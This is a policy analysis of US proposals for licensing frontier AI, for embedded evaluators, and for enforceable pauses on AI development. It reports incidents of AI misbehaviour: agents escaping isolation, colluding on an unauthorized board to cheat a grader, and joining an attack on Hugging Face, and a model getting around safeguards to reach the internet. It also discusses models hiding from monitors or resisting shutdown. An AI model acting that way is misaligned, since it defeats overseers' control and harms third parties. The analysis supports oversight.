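Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, and they are probably right about loss of control, because SAFE covers internal use and the pace of development. CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop new models. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce, because a developer can count its chips in advance. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations for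 the state include one such limit, a cap on the computing power that a company lets AI systems use for AI research. Officials would have to keep tightening the cap, because if better methods doubled what AI researchers could do with each chip, the same cap would allow twice as much research.

CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It would have to define the term carefully, because an employee who approves 200 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. As a further safeguard for what evaluators miss, SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. SAFE's main weakness, according to Hashim and colleagues, is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

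MONITOR has the clearest rule on release, but under it a company could keep running an unapproved model internally. FRONTIER, at least in its July form, is better at producing information than at stopping anyone. A strong law could combine MONITOR's rule on release with SAFE's tests of internal models and FRONTIER's detailed reporting deadlines.

### Whether the government can do the checking

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a requirement for review before release is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It thinks that, with roughly five frontier labs to assess, the government could do the work faster and more independently than private firms.

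The number of staff looks manageable. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and each review takes 12 people eight weeks. That is 1,920 person-weeks a year, or about 44 full-time evaluators. Stationing ten more inside each company would bring the total to 94. At $500,000 each, including equipment and support, they would cost $47 million a year. The draft Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to Transformer. The office would have to exempt minor updates, though, because reviewing a new version from every developer every week would take more than 560 reviewers.

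Finding qualified staff is harder than funding their positions. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. Government testers may therefore have to borrow chips from the companies they are testing. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and AI developers could pay similar fees whether or not they got a license. The office also needs time to hire, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill establishes its regulator in a single line of the definitions and sets a 180-day deadline for all the rules it requires.

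An embedded evaluator is an outside or government tester who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Such an evaluator could notice things a visiting tester would miss, such as a worrying result the company left out of its application or a promised test it never ran. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. He later argued that competition and the profit motive make self-policing inadequate, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

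ARI's model for this is the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. But bank supervisors can find problems that then go unfixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023. Evaluators who spend years in one company may also come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. Rotating them would help, as would requiring them to report disagreements directly to whoever decides on the license.

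Access raises a legal problem too. According to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock praised Anthropic's draft for giving auditors a continuing role and better access than FRONTIER does, but thought the access clause had Fourth Amendment problems. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before complying. A license could specify the evaluators' routine access and let the developer challenge any request beyond that.

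### Private verifiers and who pays them

The main alternative is a market of private verifiers. The government would license them and could revoke a license if their work proved unreliable. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science advances, while a statute would lock in one method. The July FRONTIER text gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, because a verifier whose approved models turn out to be unsafe loses its license unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

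The developer picks and pays the verifier, so verifiers may compete to be lenient. Anthropic's draft would allow payment only if it didn't depend on the result, and FRONTIER has the same rule for annual compliance audits. Verifiers would still have a reason to be lenient, because they would want the developer to hire them again. In a market with about five customers, losing one could ruin a verifier. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and it approved accounts that hid the company's debts. FRONTIER would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. They might not be able to get insurance without this protection, but it would leave the threat of losing their license as the main deterrent to lenient work.

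A better method is to stop the company from choosing who checks it. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. ARI's blueprint partly adopts this approach. Government examiners would do all the checking at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of verifiers today. If one developed, the company would eventually choose one verifier for each danger and the government would assign another.

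ARI would never delegate the decision on whether a company's safety framework is good enough. Private verifiers would only check whether the company follows it, which takes less judgment. Boeing's 737 MAX shows why the difference matters. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees, and its own officials did not fully understand a flight-control system that relied on a single sensor. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

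NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft of FRONTIER could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The worry is legitimate because a verifier that works for several developers could leak one's methods to another. The July text lets companies require auditors to read documents on site and restrict their notes. That seems a fair compromise, as long as auditors must report any limit that kept them from doing their job.

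In July, the Trump administration was weighing a hybrid, an independent regulator with industry input modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to Lau and colleagues. Brokerage firms fund that body, which writes and enforces rules for them under a federal agency's supervision. A similar regulator for AI could pay better salaries than a government office, but its independence would depend on how much say developers had over its budget and board. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, although Congress has not yet decided what those auditors must check.

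## Designing a pause that can be enforced and ended

A pause stops even the most careful developers, so the law has to define exactly which activities must stop, who decides that, and when they can resume. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*.

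The open letter of March 2023 did little of this. It asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, according to the science magazine Nautilus. It called for a halt that outsiders could verify, but didn't explain how they would do so, or how anyone could tell whether an unfinished model would be more powerful than GPT-4. No leading lab stopped. The proposals of 2026 are more specific, though none settles every clause.

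### What stops and what continues

Most designs for a field-wide pause start with large training runs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a limit on computing power to one based on dangerous capabilities, because officials can apply it before a model exists and because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. Any fixed limit will become too generous as training methods improve, so they suggest lowering it whenever a new model matches earlier ones on a broad set of tests using less computing power. If the limit were 10^26 operations and a new method matched earlier results with half as many, the limit would fall to 5 × 10^25.

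A limit on new training runs leaves developers free to improve the models they already have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban further training of these models that uses more than 10^23 operations. For a model with 10^12 active parameters, that limit allows training on about 17 billion tokens. A company could still fix errors and adapt its products, but probably couldn't run the long reinforcement learning that adds major new abilities.

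A pause should also cover AI research done by AI systems, which the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit. Otherwise a company could spend the pause having thousands of agents look for better training methods, then use everything they found as soon as the pause ended.

Existing products can normally stay on sale unless a model already in use is the danger. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that in that case, limits on training matter less than limits on running the model, so a law that stops the next model should also include a power to switch off a current one.

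Safety research is the hardest activity to exempt. Researchers have to experiment on powerful models, and work that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too. If the exemption depends on the purpose of the work, companies will describe much of their work as safety research. A list of permitted activities would be easier to enforce. It could allow researchers to test and inspect any existing model and retrain it within the 10^23 limit, as long as they told the regulator beforehand and kept the result out of products.

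### Halting one model

The two weakest designs are emergency halt orders, which would not affect the rest of the field. Anthropic's draft bill has the narrower trigger. According to CNA, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

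A judge would protect companies from orders like the unexplained one Anthropic received in June. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for loss of control, because the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself. The list of dangers also omits automated AI research, although Amodei has since asked Congress to slow that research.

Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act without a judge's approval, but only after an incident. The threshold for harm is lower, at ten deaths or $100 million in damage from something the developer or operator didn't intend the model to do. Some incidents count even if they cause no harm, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system or interfering with an order to shut it down.

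The two bills would therefore cover different cases. If tests before release showed that a model would give terrorists decisive help with a pathogen, a judge could halt it under Anthropic's draft, but the Secretary couldn't use the Kill Switch Act because nothing has happened yet. If a model already on the market resisted shutdown without hurting anyone, the Secretary could act at once, while Commerce would struggle to prove an imminent billion-dollar risk. A government that wanted both powers would have to change Anthropic's draft, which bars every other department, agency and official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

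The Kill Switch Act gives the most detail on what happens after an order. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn affected users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

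The maximum fine for defying an order, $20 million a day, is about 15 times the average daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers. For a developer earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of revenue, and the company might pay it for a while to keep a valuable model running.

The bill sets no time limit on an order and doesn't specify what a company must prove to get it lifted. The actions it lists are stopping the model from running, cutting off users and shutting it down. It doesn't list stopping training, so a company under an order could arguably keep building the successor to the model that caused the incident.

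### Making developers wait before automating research

Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period would apply to every frontier developer but restrict only the use of a new model to build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

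Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The longer delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

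The result comes from a single forecasting model, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose there are six generations of models between today's systems and superintelligence. A 60-day wait for each would delay superintelligence by 360 days if all research stopped during the waits, but by much less if older models kept doing research. A stronger rule would also cap how much research those older models could do during each wait.

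Outsiders would find this rule hard to check, because a company could break it without building a new data center or using an unusual amount of power. Inspectors would need the company's internal records of which model wrote which code and ran which experiments. Embedded evaluators could examine those records, but they would also have to judge whether an experiment was safety work, which Anthropic exempts from its own version of the rule.

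An agency that could extend the wait indefinitely could use that power to hold back a company it disliked. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan because Amodei doesn't address how to keep officials honest. Congress could allow one extension of up to 90 days and require a court's approval for any further extension.

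### Halting the whole field

The Sanders–Casar bill would stop every company from developing advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to review models. According to Sanders and Casar, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting around shutdown commands. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

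The penalties are much harsher than the Kill Switch Act's fines. A company that broke the pause or the permanent ban on superintelligence would face a "corporate death penalty", and people could go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties would deter even a company that could easily afford $20 million a day in fines.

But the threat of prison makes vague definitions a bigger problem, since American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't make clear what they forbid. The ban covers systems that "can easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. An engineer may not be able to tell beforehand whether a new model fits that description. The law could keep the broad definition as a statement of purpose and attach the criminal penalties to something measurable, such as conducting a training run above a stated size without permission.

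The pause would end once the department had rules and review procedures, even if those procedures could not detect a dangerous model. Sanders and Casar's summary also names no official who would declare the department ready. If the president could do it alone, the pause might end the day after the department opened. A better clause would require a named official to publish evidence that the reviews work and let a court check whether the official had followed the statute.

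### Chips that cannot train models

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause, built into AI chips. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can both train models and run finished ones (inference), and make inference-only chips instead. The new chips would lack some of the operations needed for training, and could block any model that had not passed safety standards. Governments would phase out the older chips, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the researchers.

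The pause could last about ten years. Customers would keep using existing models, and scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research in internationally governed "scientific preserves". In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) adds that an inference-only chip would be no use for advancing the frontier even if someone stole it or smuggled it abroad.

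The design that relies on inference-only chips is the strongest, but also the slowest to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of such chips as medium and puts them one to four years away. It notes that people could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. A government that chose this design would need another way to police existing chips in the meantime.

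That is easier for very large training runs. William Fithian, a statistician who helped write the proposal, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A developer would find it hard to hide that many chips, or to pretend for months that they were serving customers. Companies also leave records when they buy chips and claim tax deductions for them. Krueger reports that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

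The remaining 0.1% could still matter. Suppose the world has 20 million training-capable chips. Then 20,000 would be missing, a fifth of what Astra needed, and a secret project that gathered all of them could repeat Astra's training run in 20 to 30 months. If better methods halved the computing required every year, a project that started a little over two years into the pause could do it in four to six months with the same chips. A project that started at the end of the tenth year would need only about 100 chips to finish in that time.

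*Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy has a size below which training runs are too small to police. The hardwired pause is designed with this limit in mind, and its length depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. A government that wants a long pause therefore has to restrict not only chips but also research on training methods, which is much harder to check.

New chips are easier to control than old ones because the supply chain is narrow. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI breakout time* points out that governments can trace a $400 million machine more easily than a $40,000 chip. Even so, no single government controls every step. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher who worked on the proposal, says the team studied only a plan in which both the United States and China want to pause and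 can verify that the other has paused. He thinks the United States could pause alone for some time, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that it could do so without losing its lead.

A pause enforced by chips with an off switch would be easier to reverse. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving new, cryptographically signed authorizations. One of its calculations assumes two authorizations a day. At that rate, officials could stop a data center within about 12 hours by withholding the next authorization, and restart it just as quickly. But whoever held the signing key could also shut down a political opponent's business or an ally's hospitals. Inference-only chips avoid that danger, but they would give the owners of approved models years without new competitors. The law would probably have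 to regulate those owners' prices.

### What companies stopped on their own

The companies' delays in 2026 show what a pause looks like when each developer writes its own rules. Kahn (2026) reported in August, in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. In September, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI said the September pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard.

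Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks had no such trigger. The company moved pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if work on security and alignment was not good enough by then. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It will wait 14 days, a period that could grow, before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

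These delays left many activities unrestricted. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, and it had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. During the 14 days, it can still use its older models to improve their successors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near a cliff in thick fog and thinks Anthropic has slowed from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

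Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the delay happened, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. The only evidence for the original and new dates is the company's own documents. But Anthropic had already told investors in an October securities filing that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and false statements in such filings can bring legal penalties. The filing makes the delay credible, though it doesn't let anyone check what Anthropic did with the time.

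Voluntary delays tend to be short because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart in the race. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial." A law that also stopped domestic rivals could impose a longer delay. It could also require what the companies left out: a start date that officials record, a list of the training runs that stopped, and a published finding before work resumes.

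### How much computing power builds up

The size of the overhang after a pause depends on how fast computing capacity grows. If it doubles every nine months, a halt of m months multiplies it by

2^(m/9).

After 12 months, that is 2^(12/9), or about 2.5. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that better methods also double every year what developers can do with each chip.

| Length of halt | Computing capacity | Capacity with better methods |
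|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| 24 months | 6.3 times | 25 times |
| 36 months | 16 times | 128 times |

Even without a pause, developers would have had 2.5 times the computing capacity a year later, but they would have used it gradually, perhaps by training three models, each with about 36% more computing than the last. Testers could have studied the first for warning signs before anyone trained the third. If a pause stops only training, a developer can skip straight to the largest model when it ends, or repeat a 100-day training run in 40 days.

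The nine-month doubling time probably overstates how fast capacity would grow during a long halt, because companies that can't train new models would buy fewer chips. Customer demand would still keep capacity growing, but if the doubling time rose to 18 months, it would grow by a factor of only 1.6 in a year.

| Design | Does training stop? | Does overhang build up? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill and the Kill Switch Act | For one model at most | Very little, because other developers keep training |
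| Amodei's waiting period | No | Very little |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, for advanced AI | Yes, because companies can keep adding chips |
| Sanders's data center moratorium | No | No, because developers use what they have |
| Sanders–Casar bill with the moratorium | Yes, for advanced AI | More slowly, through better chips and methods |
| Inference-only chips | Yes, if governments also police older chips | Mainly through better methods |

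Sanders has therefore proposed both halves of a pause with limited overhang, but in separate bills. His data center bill would halt upgrades to AI data centers as well as new construction, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. Without the halt on upgrades, companies could replace old chips with faster ones in the same buildings. Passing both bills would make the pause much more expensive, because it would also limit how many customers existing models could serve. Allowing inference-only chips would avoid that limit, since companies could keep adding them without increasing their training capacity.

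### How two pauses in biology ended

Fear of creating something dangerous has twice stopped research in biology. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

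| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gain-of-function, 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals |
| Force | Voluntary, worldwide | Binding on new federal funding, voluntary for other work |
| Duration | About seven months | About 38 months |
| Exit rule | Until scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them | Until the government adopted a new policy |
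| Replacement | Safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment | Review of risky projects before funding |

The DNA pause had a general exit rule, but Berg's group also called for an international conference early the next year. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They still didn't know how dangerous the experiments were, but they agreed to restart most of them, with stricter precautions for those that looked riskier, and to keep deferring the riskiest. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the scientists it funded. It began to relax the rules two years later, as no harm appeared.

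The gain-of-function pause had no set date for deciding whether to end it. The government's advisory board finished its recommendations in May 2016, but the pause lasted another 19 months while officials wrote the policy. It was also too broad at first. It stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten, including work on MERS that scientists said they needed to develop treatments. The review process that replaced the pause examined only a handful of projects in its first years, mostly out of public view. Critics never accepted that the process was strict enough, and in May 2025 President Trump halted funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again.

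An AI pause would be harder to end well than either of these. Most biologists could work on something else for a few months, and none of them owed billions of dollars for idle equipment. The biologists at Asilomar could restart with small experiments inside sealed rooms, where a mistake would probably harm few people. But they were helped by having a firm date for a decision and something ready to replace the halt. The gain-of-function pause suggests that the law should also set deadlines for the officials who write the new rules and create a quick procedure for exempting useful work.

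### Deciding when to restart

Officials need evidence that their tests have improved during the pause. They could have one team secretly train dangerous behavior into models and ask a second team to find it. If the second team finds 45 of 50 planted flaws, its success rate on flaws of that kind is 90%. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, so the law should require a high score and a variety of flaws designed by people outside the testing office.

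In a 12-month pause, the regulator could publish its results in month nine. If the testers have reached the required score, the regulator would certify this and licensing would begin. If they haven't, the legislature would have three months to vote on an extension of up to six months, during which the testers would try again. The law would also have to state whether the pause continues or lapses if the legislature doesn't vote.

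Developers shouldn't go straight from a pause to the largest training run they have the capacity for. Suppose the first run after the pause can be at most 1.4 times as large as the largest before it, and the limit rises by the same factor every three months if tests of the latest models find nothing alarming. If developers' capacity grew to 2.5 times its earlier level during a 12-month pause, the limit would allow a run of that size in three steps. But their capacity would keep growing, so the limit would hold them back for about 18 months after the pause. The regulator would have to keep checking training runs throughout that period.

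## Which governments are likely to act

In 2026, governments' actions on AI often differed from their announcements. President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and two weeks later endorsed outside safety audits. China's foreign ministry rejected calls for a slowdown, but Chinese officials already vet public chatbots before they launch. Laws, orders and votes are therefore a better guide than speeches to whether a government would adopt licensing or a pause.

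### What pushes governments and what holds them back

Incidents put the most pressure on governments to act, and the July break-in at Hugging Face created more than any other. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found one another on an unauthorized message board, where they worked out how to cheat and how to fool the automated grader. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading worked.

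The three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on July 7 to 13. They had too many records to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They were not confident they would have noticed if it lied. Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that there might not be another warning before it was too late.

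Members of Congress responded quickly with the AI Kill Switch Act, and a bill to set standards for controlling agents followed in September. But by early December Congress had passed none of the bills on frontier models.

The incidents seem to have changed how much Americans care about AI more than what they think of it. In February, before the break-in, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In September the figure was 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But in November, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects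 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll asked about AI and data centers together, so some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

Companies have asked for rules too. After Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all agreed with him. That makes it harder for a government to argue that regulation would ruin the industry. But political groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had also spent more than $55 million on candidates of both parties before the midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). In the article's poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters of likely voters said such money would make them less likely to support a candidate.

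But Trump has an economic reason not to act. The Associated Press reports that he sees AI as an engine of the American stock market. Shares in Micron, Intel and other chip companies fell by up to 7% after the executives' call for a slowdown, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. A binding halt would presumably do more damage than the call did, and any president who signed one would get the blame.

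Fear of rivals also discourages governments from acting, and it seems to influence Trump more than the public. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

### What voters say about a slowdown

Support for a pause depends a lot on how pollsters ask about it. The highest figure from 2026 comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which found that 68% of voters and 63% of Republicans favored the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such measures, found just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove their systems are safe.

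Support is lower when the question mentions what people would give up. A Public First poll for Politico asked people in six countries whether developers should pause to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or continue for the sake of the benefits. About half chose the pause, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that people who voted for Trump in 2024 favored the pause by only 44% to 40%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted development to slow down but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with slowing down.

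In the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 78% of Americans wanted new AI programs that make important decisions, such as those on hiring or insurance claims, to pass a government test first, and 80% supported a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. No poll here included a question about licensing frontier models. The question about testing is the closest, but it covers narrower software.

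| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | The same, in slightly different words | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
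| Public First, September 13–15, 2026 | More than 2,000 people in each of six countries | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18, 2026 | 2,051 US adults | How development should proceed | Slow down, but do not stop |

A politician can therefore count on broad support for testing and oversight, but support for a general halt could shrink once opponents bring up lost cures and China. Voters don't insist on an international agreement first. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that registered voters in May split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries or act independently. About six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently, so they may be more willing to support a national law than a treaty.

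### Trump's words and actions

Trump answered the executives on September 14. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Five days later he announced plans for an AI task force, and on September 29 he signed an accord with the heads of the leading companies at a White House lunch.

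Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, described the accord between Trump and AI industry leaders as an attempt to sidestep new government rules just before the election. It has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an independent outside auditor, and puts a board committee in charge of the results.

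On December 3, officials met with the companies and agreed on deadlines. The companies are to hire the auditor and form the internal team by December 31, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract before the auditor has examined anything, and the White House announced no penalty for missing it.

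Still, the accord was a real change. Administration officials had distrusted safety evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slowing AI down, and David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". The accord also states that it "may make sense to codify" the steps in law later. Trump had already moved toward control before the accord. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a more cautious approach in two directives from early June. Within days of those directives, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline.

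Trump's actions suggest that he will intervene against a particular model, or when voters are worried, but that he prefers tools he controls and can drop, such as a private letter to one company or an accord with no penalties. A licensing statute with published criteria, deadlines and appeals would take away much of his discretion, as would a pause that only a court or Congress could end.

### State laws that stop short of a license

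The states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires frameworks but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York has also opened a register for these developers. In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

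Under all three laws, a developer can release any model it wants if it files its documents, pays for its audits and reports its accidents. California's restraint is the most significant, because several leading developers are based there and the state would have the best chance of enforcing a license. Its governor vetoed SB 1047, which was stricter than SB 53 but did not require a license either.

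More states will probably copy these laws. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships, according to Lau and colleagues. But since January the Justice Department has had a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*. The threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from trying something as ambitious as a license, though it did not stop Illinois from passing its audit law in July.

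In November, Americans passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats opposed an AI data center in their own community, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Their main complaints were noise, energy use and the environment. A developer that loses one site can usually build in another town, so these measures slow the growth of computing power a little without limiting what anyone does with it. The measures are better evidence of anger at the industry than of support for a pause on training.

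### What a divided government can pass

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans there. If Trump vetoes the bill, they will need two-thirds of each house to override him, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

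In September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill over a safety bill, and that no committee would take it up before the election. Cruz has since said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV. He will no longer chair the Commerce Committee then, but his vote would be one of the four.

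The hardest disagreement may be over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The White House's proposal for Congress would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary of AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Most licensing plans need a regulator, and many Democrats want to keep the state laws. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would preempt only weaker state laws, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. She may go ahead without him, which would please her own party but could lose her some of the Republican votes the bill needs to become law.

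Democrats also disagree among themselves about which committee should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI, while some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Sanders will probably chair the committee on health, education and labor, which is not the obvious committee for his bill to ban superintelligence.

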